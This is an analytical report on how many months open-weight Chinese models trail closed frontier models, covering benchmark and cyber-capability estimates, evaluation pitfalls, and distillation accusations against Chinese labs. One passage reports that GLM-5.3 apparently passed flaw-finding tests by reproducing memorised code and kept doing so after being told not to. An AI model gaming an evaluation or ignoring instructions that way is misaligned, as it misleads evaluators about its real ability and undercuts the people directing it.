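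Other estimates fall in the same range. CAISI also found GLM-5.2's cyber ability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which put it four months behind on cyber, compared with six overall. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research estimated a lag of about 5.7 months after running 291 tasks and measuring how long each would take a person. The newest estimate, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* from October 2026, uses a cyber version of the ECI. It found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3, released in August, matched the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier.

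In July, UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3 but did not give a lag in months (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). On The Last Ones, one of the two tests, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models had finished it in six and seven.

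The second test, ExploitBench, measures whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack. It uses 41 real flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Kimi K3 scored 32%, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the American leaders' average as 76%. Kimi K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, the most serious outcome, while the leaders did so on about 20 of the 41 flaws.

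The frontier passed Kimi K3's level on ExploitBench at least 3.3 months before Kimi K3 came out. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic launched on 7 April, scored 57% in CAISI's GLM-5.2 report, well above Kimi K3's 32%. The two scores come from different reports, but both reports include GLM-5.2 and its score differs between them by less than three points, so the results are close enough to compare.

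Open-weight models are still quite capable despite lagging by half a year. Epoch's researchers used GLM-5.3 to develop working exploits from Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. They did this for six releases, at about $1,000 each.

### Why the estimates differ

Estimated lags for the same two models vary widely depending on who tests them and how. The table shows how many months each model was behind the closed model it matched.

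| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own results | about 2 | 2 or less |
| Artificial Analysis index, from yaroslavvb | 2.2 | 3.4 |
| Short cyber tasks, from AISI | 5 | 4 |
| Simulated network attacks, from AISI | at least 7 | just under 7 |
| Overall ability, from CAISI | 8 | 6 |

The developers' own figures show the shortest gaps. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its report, V4 Pro was about as good as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. CAISI reproduced one of DeepSeek's scores, on GPQA Diamond, so DeepSeek's measurements seem to be honest. But its report left out the tests on which V4 Pro did worst, including ARC-AGI-2 and CAISI's hacking challenges, and it could not have included PortBench, which CAISI keeps private. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8, the older of which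 was two months old, but CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than Claude Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

Moonshot published 35 benchmark results for Kimi K3, which beat GPT-5.6 Sol, released a week earlier, on 19 of them. scaling01 points out that 24 of the 35 test vision or agentic work (tasks in which a model uses tools over many steps). None of the 35 covers long documents, serious mathematics, or cyber and other safety-relevant skills. On FrontierMath, Epoch's collection of very hard mathematics problems, Kimi K3 scored below the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro.

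#### Public and private questions

A model may score higher on a public test because it picked up the questions in training, or because its developer kept adjusting it until the score rose. Epoch thinks open-weight developers do more of this adjusting than closed ones, so it believes its own four-month estimate of the gap is probably too low.

In spring 2026, open-weight models trailed closed models by roughly four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones, according to a comparison covering nine public and eight private benchmarks. The comparison divides each benchmark into score thresholds, usually five percentage points apart, and measures the time between the first closed model crossing a threshold and the first open-weight model doing so. DeepSeek-R1, for example, crossed several thresholds in January 2025 that OpenAI's o1-preview had crossed 4.3 months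 earlier.

This is the best evidence that public tests overstate how good open-weight models are, but it doesn't show that the lag measured on private tests is right. Few benchmarks test every important model, so deciding which pairs to count takes judgement. Private tests can also favour closed models. OpenAI has had access to FrontierMath problems, and anyone who tests a closed model on ARC-AGI has to send the questions to its developer's servers. If closed models gained from either, they crossed the thresholds too early, and the lag measured on private tests is too long.

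Code that a model remembers from training can raise its scores even when the test is new. The security company Irregular asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws that testers had planted in open-source code. According to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026), remembered code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined. In other tests, the model repeatedly reproduced remembered code after Irregular told it not to. This makes any lag measured on public code less certain, but it doesn't alone show that GLM-5.3 is weaker than its scores suggest, because Irregular has seen closed models use remembered code too.

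#### The choice of tasks

The Artificial Analysis index gives shorter lags than the ECI partly because it measures something different. scaling01 calculates that coding problems and agentic tasks make up 58% of its weight, and considers it more a measure of everyday usefulness than of general ability. On that index, Kimi K3 was only about 1.5 months behind. Chinese developers have evidently put much of their effort into the work that customers pay for. If users choose models for coding, a short lag in coding matters more to step 4 of the selection argument than a long lag in mathematics.

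Price matters for the same reason. In AISI's tests, tasks that both models solved reliably cost $15.17 each with Claude Opus 4.6 and $6.12 with GLM-5.2. In a similar comparison, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28. Customers who don't need the best model may therefore switch from a careful leader to a cheaper follower well before the follower catches up.

#### How the evaluator runs the model

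Evaluators who want to keep their questions secret often test Chinese models through an outside hosting company instead of the developer's own service. These companies sometimes run open-weight models badly, and the errors can be hard to notice. The errors lower a model's score and make its lag look longer than it is.

CAISI avoided this by downloading the weights and running DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 on servers it controlled. It then checked its set-up by reproducing some of the developers' own scores. Even so, GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10% lower on mathematics until CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai recommended, which mostly told the model how to lay out its answer. AISI didn't tune its set-up for the open-weight models and says it probably underestimates them slightly.

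#### Objections to CAISI

Critics of the government tests mostly object to their token limits. CAISI allowed a million tokens per task, weighted by type, on PortBench and the hacking challenges, and The Last Ones stops at 100 million. A model that reasons at length can run out of tokens before it has done its best. One critic suspects that this happened to Kimi K3, and reports that GLM-5.2 beat Claude Opus 4.6 on a private test of security research, whereas CAISI rated the two about equal. Others point out that CAISI runs and scores ARC-AGI-2 differently from the organisation that maintains it, so the two sets of results cannot be combined. CAISI scored Claude Opus 4.6 at 63%, while the official figure is about 69%.

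CAISI's tables show some weaknesses in its evaluations. Abstract reasoning counted for a fifth of DeepSeek V4 Pro's result, but CAISI measured it with only one benchmark. CAISI also ran the model on only some of the hacking challenges and estimated its results on the rest. Kimi K3's overall cyber score depended entirely on the 41 tasks in ExploitBench. PortBench is private, which prevents cheating but also keeps others from checking it.

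The Commerce Department also has an interest in showing that American companies lead. These objections justify wider error bars, but they aren't enough to dismiss the eight-month estimate, because Epoch placed DeepSeek V4 Pro at the same level using mostly public benchmarks. CAISI has also published short lags, such as four months for GLM-5.2 on cyber, which matches AISI's shortest estimate.

Evaluators can also have an interest in making the gap look small. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) describes Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3, a rival's model. It produced complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, nearly as many as Claude Mythos Preview's 56. Anthropic argues that open-weight releases like this one are dangerous, and that argument is stronger if the model seems close behind. But Claude Mythos Preview was already four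 to five months old, so the result doesn't show that GLM-5.3 had caught up with the leading models of August. Barry's figure for GLM-5.3's lag is longer, at six to seven months.

### Is the lag growing?

By most general measures, the lag has grown since January 2025, but it shows no clear direction within 2026. It was longest at the beginning. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* (2025), by the makers of WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems, reports that open-weight models took more than a year to match GPT-4, which Meta's Llama 3.1-405B did in July 2024. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026), Cloutier, Kan and colleagues found that the same model was the first open one to pass GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind the early ChatGPT, on benchmarks they assembled for that period.

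In December 2024, open-weight models were still far behind on hard questions. Epoch AI found that OpenAI's o1 beat the best open-weight model at the time, Microsoft's Phi-4, by 20 percentage points on GPQA Diamond and by 29 on a set of difficult mathematics problems. In the 17-benchmark comparison, the gap was smallest in January 2025, when DeepSeek-R1 was released, on both public and private tests.

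The table shows how far behind some leading open-weight models were on the day of their release. The dates and scores come from Epoch's ECI, from the September 2026 edition for DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K3 and from the May edition for the others.

| Open-weight model | Released | ECI | First model to reach that level | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 139.7 | o1 | about 1 |
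| Qwen3-235B Thinking | July 2025 | 145.8 | o3 | 3.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 146.5 | o3 | 7.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 148.2 | GPT-5 | 5.7 |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 149.9 | GPT-5 | 8.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 151.6 | Gemini 3 Pro | 5.0 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 157.3 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 4.4 |

The lag was only one month in January 2025, and no later model in the table came close to that. Since then, it has risen and fallen with the timing of releases on both sides. For example, GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6 came out 13 days apart, but their lags differ by three months. The lag has shrunk since December 2025 but grown since January 2025.

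Averages are steadier. Epoch AI found an average lag of three months and an average gap of 7 points between January 2023 and October 2025. From January to May 2026, the averages were four months and 8 points. The increase is small, and the earlier average lag combines the long lags of 2023 with the short ones of early 2025.

CAISI's earlier testing is also consistent with a lag of more than five months at the end of 2025. CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, was a modest improvement on DeepSeek's V3.1. It was still behind Claude Opus 4, which was then five and a half months old, in software engineering and hacking.

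#### The evidence that the lag is shrinking

Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the time open-weight models take to catch up halves with each era of language models. They define three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agents) and use different benchmarks for each. In the reasoning era, open-weight models took 8.5 months to match o1-preview, the first model of that era. In the agentic era, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months.

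Three eras are very few to draw a trend from, and the result depends on which model starts each one. GPT-5.2 did better than Claude Opus 4.5 on Cloutier and colleagues' own agentic benchmarks, and GLM-5.2 took six months to pass GPT-5.2. The method also measures how soon someone matches the first model of an era, by which time the leaders may have released several better ones. Cloutier and colleagues acknowledge some of the limits, noting that they still prefer Claude Fable 5 for their own work even though Kimi K3 beats it on their benchmarks.

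Comparisons with o1 and o1-preview show how much these choices matter. On the ECI, DeepSeek matched o1 within about a month. On the benchmarks of Cloutier and colleagues, DeepSeek took 8.5 months to match o1-preview, and did so with an updated R1. On WeirdML, no open-weight model had matched o1-preview after 11 months.

Two other measures also show the gap narrowing. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used the Artificial Analysis index and found a lag of almost ten months for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 and of two to three and a half months in mid-2026. The early lags are noisy because the index scores old models on today's hard tests, where weak models bunch together near zero. AISI's cyber figures are stronger evidence because AISI compared old and new models on the same 70 short tasks. It measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January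 and September 2025, and 4 to 7 months for those released in spring 2026.

Cyber therefore seems to be an area where the followers gained ground, at least until mid-2026. It is unclear whether this has continued, because Epoch's lag of six to seven months for October 2026 is longer than AISI's four months for short tasks, although the tests differ. AISI also warns that its result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match the large gains that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* uses other organisations' data to give a general lag of four to eight months. It says the lag has narrowed over two years, which is correct if measured from the long lags of 2023.

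#### The newest models

Kimi K3 is the strongest case for a short lag, but it stayed close to the leaders only until they improved. It was about five points behind the ECI record in July and almost 17 behind in November, after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2. At their usual pace, the leaders take more than a year to gain 17 points, though they had passed Kimi K3's level only eight months earlier, in March.

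Alibaba's Qwen4-Max, released a week later, may have closed part of the gap. To return the gap to the 8 points of early 2026, Qwen4-Max would have to score about 166, roughly nine points more than any Chinese model on Epoch's September list. If no Chinese developer reaches that score soon, the forward-looking lag is growing, even though the backward-looking lag still looks much as it did in the spring.

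## How do followers catch up?

The best Chinese developers trail the frontier by roughly half a year, despite having far less computing power than the leaders. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). How the followers keep up matters for the selection argument, because a careful leader's head start lasts longer if they depend on its models than if they make their own progress.

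Epoch AI considers three ways for a developer to make up for having less compute. It can invent better methods, copy the leaders' methods, or train on the outputs of the leaders' models. Each can make training more efficient, but the gap narrows only if followers benefit more than leaders do. If a new algorithm halves the compute everyone needs, a company with ten times as much compute as a rival keeps its tenfold advantage.

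### Inventing better methods

A shortage of compute pushes developers to use it efficiently, and DeepSeek has been good at this. For example, it invented group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which reduces the compute needed for reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times, and training makes it more likely to repeat whatever scored well. A standard algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), uses a second model, usually about as large as the first, to predict how well each attempt will turn out. GRPO doesn't need the second model.

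In *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the model answers each question 16 times. GRPO then subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. If four of the 16 answers are right and a right answer earns one point, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer then counts +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58, so training can favour the right answers without a second model to judge them.

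Epoch AI adds that a company with small training runs risks less by trying an unproven idea than one with enormous runs, which may prefer a recipe it knows. But Epoch AI thinks the leaders probably still invent more. Most of an AI company's compute goes to experiments, and testing whether an algorithm keeps working at a larger scale takes a lot of compute. Some inventions, such as the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, also help more as training runs grow.

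The leaders can also pay staff more. Junior research scientists earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. The leaders' salaries are still about twice as high after adjusting for living costs. OpenAI and Google produced modern language models, the laws relating their performance to their size, and reasoning models. Epoch concedes that these ideas might not have needed much compute, but they came from companies that had it.

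Chinese commentators think this underrates their developers. Fudan University's *America's “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) credits DeepSeek with new designs that make models cheaper to run, and argues that nobody could obtain such designs by training on another model's answers. That argument is right, and the designs are good evidence that DeepSeek does more than copy. But DeepSeek publishes its methods, so the leaders can use them too. The designs therefore improve DeepSeek's models without giving it a lasting advantage.

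### Copying methods

Methods spread between companies through gossip, researchers changing jobs, and published work. Announcing a breakthrough helps competitors even when the announcement explains little, because they learn that it is possible and put serious effort into achieving it themselves.

Epoch AI gives an example from biology. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of proteins far better than any earlier program. Within seven months, a small academic team came fairly close with RoseTTAFold, which scored about 80% on a standard measure of accuracy against AlphaFold 2's 90% and used about half the training compute. The team knew the broad outline of AlphaFold 2's design but not its detailed architecture or training method, which DeepMind published the day RoseTTAFold came out.

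#### From o1 to DeepSeek-R1

The best-known case in AI is OpenAI's o1. OpenAI released an early version, o1-preview, in September 2024 and the full model that December. It said it had used large-scale reinforcement learning to train the model to reason in writing before answering, and that results improved with more of this training and with more time spent reasoning. It published benchmark scores, and paying customers could try the model. OpenAI kept secret the algorithm, the training problems and how it scored answers, and showed users only a summary of the model's reasoning.

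DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, four months after o1-preview. Guo and colleagues started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which DeepSeek had trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of text. They gave it problems in mathematics, programming and logic whose answers a computer can check, with no worked solutions to imitate, and rewarded it only for correct answers in the right format. In each of 10,400 training steps, the model made 16 attempts at each of 32 problems, about 5.3 million attempts in all. Its score on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew much longer, and it began checking its work and trying other approaches.

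This first model, R1-Zero, was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese in the middle of an argument. To fix that, the team built R1 in four stages:

1. They fine-tuned the base model (trained it further on a small set of examples) with a few thousand readable pieces of reasoning.
2. They ran reinforcement learning on reasoning problems again, with an added reward for keeping to one language.
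3. They had the model write many answers, kept the best, mixed in ordinary material and fine-tuned it again. This stage used about 800,000 examples, according to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey of such methods.
4. They ran reinforcement learning a second time and rewarded helpful and harmless answers as well as correct ones.

These stages made R1 much better at following instructions and at writing, but did little for its reasoning. R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME, two points above R1-Zero, and 71.5% on GPQA Diamond, four points below R1-Zero. The team found that the reward for keeping to one language slightly worsened performance, but kept it because people preferred reasoning they could read. So a follower in a hurry gave up a little performance for an alignment benefit, which one would not expect under the selection argument. But readable reasoning also pleases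 customers, so the choice may have made commercial sense.

Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train and guesses that o1 took ten times as much. Several other developers also released reasoning models within months of o1, some of them with several times less compute.

DeepSeek could have copied OpenAI's method or trained on o1's reasoning, and OpenAI accused it of the latter. R1-Zero is strong evidence that DeepSeek didn't need o1's reasoning, because the model learned to reason without the training stage where such examples would most naturally have been used. But R1-Zero was trained from V3-Base, and Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the web pages used to train V3-Base included many answers written by OpenAI models, which they say they did not add on purpose. They also think that V3-Base could produce plausible attempts for reinforcement learning to work on because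 it had been trained on a lot of mathematical and programming text.

#### Whether copying favours followers

Epoch AI doubts that copying could make up for a tenfold shortage of compute. Even a company that understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, while the leaders kept advancing. MiniMax and Z.ai still use much more compute on experiments than on the final training of their models, so copying hasn't removed their need for research. The leaders can copy too. OpenAI and Google can read DeepSeek's papers, and researchers move to the leaders as well as away from them. Epoch reports a rumour that Anthropic reproduced OpenAI's reasoning method within about two weeks of the o1 announcement.

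Epoch asks whether copying lets a follower compete for first place, but the selection argument only requires that a follower can undercut a careful leader by arriving before the leader has used its lead. R1 shows that catching up can take about four months when the leader announces that a method works and roughly what it is. R1 may not be typical, because reasoning gave a much larger jump in efficiency than most inventions do, and nearly every developer was trying to reproduce it at once.

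### Training on a leader's outputs

RLHF Book's *Synthetic Data and Modern Post-training Methods* traces the term "distillation" to a 2015 paper by Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues. It originally meant training a small "student" model to match the full output distribution of a larger "teacher". For a language model, that distribution is the probability the teacher assigns to every possible next token. Companies that sell access to their models don't reveal enough of these probabilities, so a rival can only collect the text the teacher writes and train on that. Most people now call this distillation, and many researchers call the collected text synthetic data.

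*How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, a post by Nathan Lambert (natolambert), who helped build the open model Olmo 3, describes current practice. One of his examples is research-level physics, where American models are far ahead. A developer that wants to catch up would go through four steps.

The developer begins by choosing prompts, in this case physics problems. Lambert thinks this is often the hardest part, because a typical set contains about a million prompts and the developer will later want problems that it can check automatically. It then has the stronger model answer the prompts and saves the answers, ideally with the reasoning behind each one, since answers without reasoning are very hard to learn from. After removing the bad answers, it fine-tunes its own model to predict the remaining text token by token. Its model picks up the stronger model's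 habits along with its skills, which is why some Chinese models have introduced themselves as Claude.

The last step is reinforcement learning, where the teacher is much less useful. The student has to learn from its own attempts, and producing them takes most of the compute. In the February 2026 Interconnects post *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Lambert points out that another model's answers can't replace those attempts. The teacher can still write problems or grade answers, but Lambert considers using it for grading messy and the strongest models too expensive for that.

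The fine-tuning step in distillation can work with little data. In *Why Can Distillation Work with Limited Resources?*, Hu, Lu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a base model on fewer than 920 examples. The resulting model reasoned better than both the base model and models trained with reinforcement learning alone. It also used more logical connectives and more often tried a problem from several angles. A developer can do without distillation, as DeepSeek did with R1-Zero, but distillation takes few resources to get a model started.

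#### What the student loses

DeepSeek distilled R1 into several smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, which give the clearest picture of how much capability survives distillation. Epoch AI compares their scores with R1's. Active parameters are the ones a model uses for each token.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
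| Qwen 32B student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen 14B student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen 7B student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Scores on MATH, a set of competition problems easier than the AIME's, hardly fall until the student is tiny. Scores on GPQA fall more. GPQA questions have four possible answers, so guessing gets 25%. The 32-billion-parameter student keeps about 80% of the teacher's advantage over guessing, and the 1.5-billion-parameter one keeps less than 20%. This is probably because GPQA requires a lot of scientific knowledge, and a small model has less room to store it.

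The largest student is also smaller relative to R1 than it looks in the table. R1 uses only 37 billion parameters for any one token but has 671 billion in total, about 20 times as many as the student. Distillation therefore preserved most of R1's reasoning ability in a much smaller model, as long as that model did nearly as much arithmetic per token as R1.

To estimate how much compute this saves, Epoch compared the distilled students with ordinary models that had the same scores. The ordinary models needed several times as much pre-training (the initial training on a large amount of text) on GPQA, and hundreds of times as much or more on MATH. Epoch distrusts these figures because they vary so much between benchmarks, so it looked for cases that cover a wider range of skills. Olmo 3, whose training included distillation, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the tokens. OpenAI's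 "mini" models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models they were distilled from. In blind comparisons, people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time, although the mini models are clearly worse on some benchmarks, especially those that test factual recall.

Epoch concludes that distillation may let a developer come close to the leaders' broad abilities with several times less compute, though probably not ten times less. It thinks distillation is the only one of the three methods that clearly favours followers. A company that already has the best models has no stronger teacher to learn from. Leaders do distil their own large models into cheaper ones, but that doesn't raise the frontier much.

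#### How much data it takes

DeepSeek's distillation of R1 used about 800,000 examples of roughly 5,000 tokens each, or 4 billion tokens in total. Epoch estimates that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude, 25 times as many. Epoch multiplied 10 million exchanges by Lambert's assumption of about 10,000 tokens per exchange. RLHF Book and Interconnects list the sizes of some other well-known synthetic datasets.

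| Data | Examples or exchanges | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford Alpaca (2023) | 52,000 | 10 million |
| Tülu 3 (2024) | about 1 million | 500 million |
| R1's answers, for the Qwen students (2025) | 800,000 | 4 billion |
| OpenThoughts 3 (2025) | 1.2 million | 10 billion |
| Olmo 3's fine-tuning set (2025) | not given | 20 billion |
| MiniMax's exchanges with Claude, as estimated by Epoch (2026) | at least 10 million | 100 billion |

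MiniMax probably trained on far fewer than 100 billion tokens of Claude's text. Lambert says developers mostly use a strong model to clean up and refine data they already have, and generate many tokens to get a few good ones. He still thinks this much data could "meaningfully improve" a model's later stages of training. The estimate shows that MiniMax had more than enough data for distillation to work, so a lack of text is unlikely to have held it back.

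### The accusations

The figures for MiniMax come from Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026). Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, against its terms of service and its ban on commercial use from China. Distillation isn't illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using their models' outputs to train competing models.

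MiniMax had over 13 million exchanges with Claude, mostly about programming and tool use. Moonshot had over 3.4 million, about tool use, programming, data analysis and computer vision. DeepSeek had over 150,000, in which it collected Claude's reasoning, had Claude grade answers and asked for politically safe versions of sensitive questions. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

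Followers who distil a new model can start learning from it the day after it comes out, so the remaining lag is mostly the time they need to train and test their own.

Lambert, in Interconnects, thinks DeepSeek's share would have a negligible effect on a model like V4. He assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which would mean DeepSeek collected 1.5 to 4 billion tokens. The upper figure equals the size of the entire dataset used to train the Qwen students. His assessment is fair for a very large model with its own reinforcement learning, but the same data could make a real difference to a narrower skill.

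The US government took up the issue in April. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, issued a memorandum on "adversarial distillation" that called on companies and the government to share information. The State Department told its diplomats to raise the subject abroad, and a House committee approved a bill against the theft of AI models, as Fudan University recounts. In July, US officials accused Moonshot of distilling American models to build Kimi K3. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that researchers objected that the officials had shown no evidence, and that some pointed to Kimi K3's technical innovations.

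The most detailed government accusation came on 8 September, when the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies allege that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai have extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and that distillation is the core of these companies' development strategy.

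OpenAI followed on 30 September by accusing Moonshot of distilling its models (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). It said it had broken up a campaign dating back to July to extract its models' hidden reasoning. According to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*, OpenAI had found related activity across more than 15,000 users and tied a core group of them to people linked to Moonshot.

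#### What the accused replied

The Chinese government has responded more fully than the companies. Its commerce ministry called the September accusations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones. The ministry also accused the United States of seeking a monopoly over computing power, according to Chen and Li (2026), *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, in the state-run *Global Times*. *China says US accusations of AI theft are ‘groundless’*, in The Straits Times, reports that the foreign ministry attributed China's progress to "self-reliance". Shepard (2026), in *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US*, quotes a spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington, who called the accusations a deliberate attack on China's AI industry.

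Moonshot declined to comment in September but has previously denied developing its models through distillation. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai didn't immediately respond to the Associated Press, whose report appears in Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026).

The charge of double standards has some merit. Stanford researchers built Alpaca on the outputs of OpenAI's models, and nobody called it an attack. American companies also learn from Chinese models. According to the investment firm Sequoia Capital, Thinking Machines used data generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to begin fine-tuning its Inkling model. But Moonshot had published Kimi K2.5 for others to use, while Anthropic forbids what it says MiniMax did with Claude.

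#### What Chinese documents show

Much of the evidence comes from companies and agencies with an interest in the outcome. Anthropic, for example, supports limits on chip sales to China and argues that distillation is a reason to keep them. Reuters provided a more independent check in November by reviewing more than 300 Chinese research papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. The Straits Times published the findings in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*.

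Reuters found that distillation had spread from research into ordinary industrial use, with software to automate it and workers who specialize in preparing the data. In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1, translated them with GPT-4o mini and produced 10,750 examples in two languages to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. Alibaba researchers reported in April 2025 that they had used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material in languages other than Chinese. Government documents encourage distillation as a way to make AI cheaper for manufacturers but contain no instruction to distil American models.

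The papers show that the practice is common and fairly open. They are weaker evidence about how Chinese developers reached their current position, because most of the examples involve smaller student models and teacher models, such as GPT-4o, that were well behind the frontier by 2026.

### How much of the catching-up is distillation?

A US official familiar with talks between the US and China in July told Reuters that Washington believes industrial-scale distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. But two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations said it was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

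The advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI doesn't settle the matter. It lists the models that each company allegedly distilled but gives little idea of how much data they took or how much it improved their own models. Some of its dates are also odd. It names twelve American models that DeepSeek supposedly used for R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but at least eight of them, including GPT-5, came out after R1's release in January 2025. Some of the data from these later models could have gone into updates of R1 and V3, but it can't explain how R1 caught up with o1, which isn't on the list.

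The agencies also say that Moonshot extracted significant amounts of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Kimi K3 came out the month after Fable 5, so Lambert thinks Fable 5 probably had no effect on it. MiniMax switched to a new Claude model within a day, which shows that Moonshot could have begun collecting data at once. But fine-tuning on a teacher model's answers is followed by a long process of further filtering and reinforcement learning, which leaves little time.

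More broadly, Lambert thinks distillation is becoming less important. When fine-tuning produced most of the improvement on a base model, good examples from a stronger model helped a lot. Reinforcement learning now contributes a larger share, and a developer has to do that itself. He also says the strongest model is often not the best teacher, because its answers can be hard to fit into another model's training. The OpenThoughts and Olmo teams had trouble using the strongest models this way and sometimes did better with a smaller one. If an open-weight model teaches nearly as well as Claude or GPT, blocking access to closed models won't achieve much.

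Xu (2026) visited most of the leading Chinese laboratories and argues in a newsletter essay, *Why Do (Some) Chinese AI Labs Distill?*, that distillation is mainly a way to get data. American developers buy examples from companies such as Scale, Surge and Mercor, which pay skilled people to produce them. China has no comparable industry, so independent developers such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax distill instead. Developers inside large companies, such as Alibaba and ByteDance, can use data from the rest of the business. Xu expects that cutting off access would hurt the independents until Chinese suppliers appeared. In the month the essay was published, Anthropic accused Alibaba of distilling Claude on a large scale, so the big companies may rely on distillation more than he thought.

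R1-Zero shows that Chinese developers could work without distillation, as the sceptics argue, but it doesn't show that distillation saves them little time. Epoch estimates that distillation cuts the compute needed several-fold. At the rate the largest training runs are growing, a threefold saving equals almost nine months of growth, compared with a lag of four to eight months. The time saved is shorter if one also counts the leaders' improvements in method, which speed up their progress, and Epoch calls its evidence patchy. Even so, a saving of a few months is plausible, and it would make distillation one of the larger reasons the lag is so short. The companies also seem to find distillation useful, since MiniMax wouldn't otherwise have gone to the trouble of 13 million exchanges.

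A developer that does nothing but distill another's models will stay behind, but one that also has good data of its own can get ahead if new versions come out quickly. Interconnects gives an example from inside Anthropic, where Claude Sonnet, which Lambert thinks learned a lot from the larger Claude Opus, was at one time the better model. This is a counterexample to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's claim in September that "the Chinese distill our models and they can never get ahead of us."

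#### What would settle it

The most direct test of whether followers depend on distillation is to cut off their access and see whether they slow down. Anthropic has partly done this. According to IBTimes UK, it said in the autumn that early evidence showed its new safeguards had cut the data that distillers collected by about 90% to 99%. If distilling Claude had been the main source of their progress, the companies that relied on it should have fallen behind.

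But they seem to have switched to distilling another model. *The Information*, a technology news site, reported in October that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied heavily on GPT-6 Astra's outputs to train their newest models, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash 1017 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. The report cited anonymous sources, and neither company had confirmed it. If it is true, the companies valued distillation enough to look for a substitute, and the effect of Anthropic's safeguards alone can't show what would happen without any distillation.

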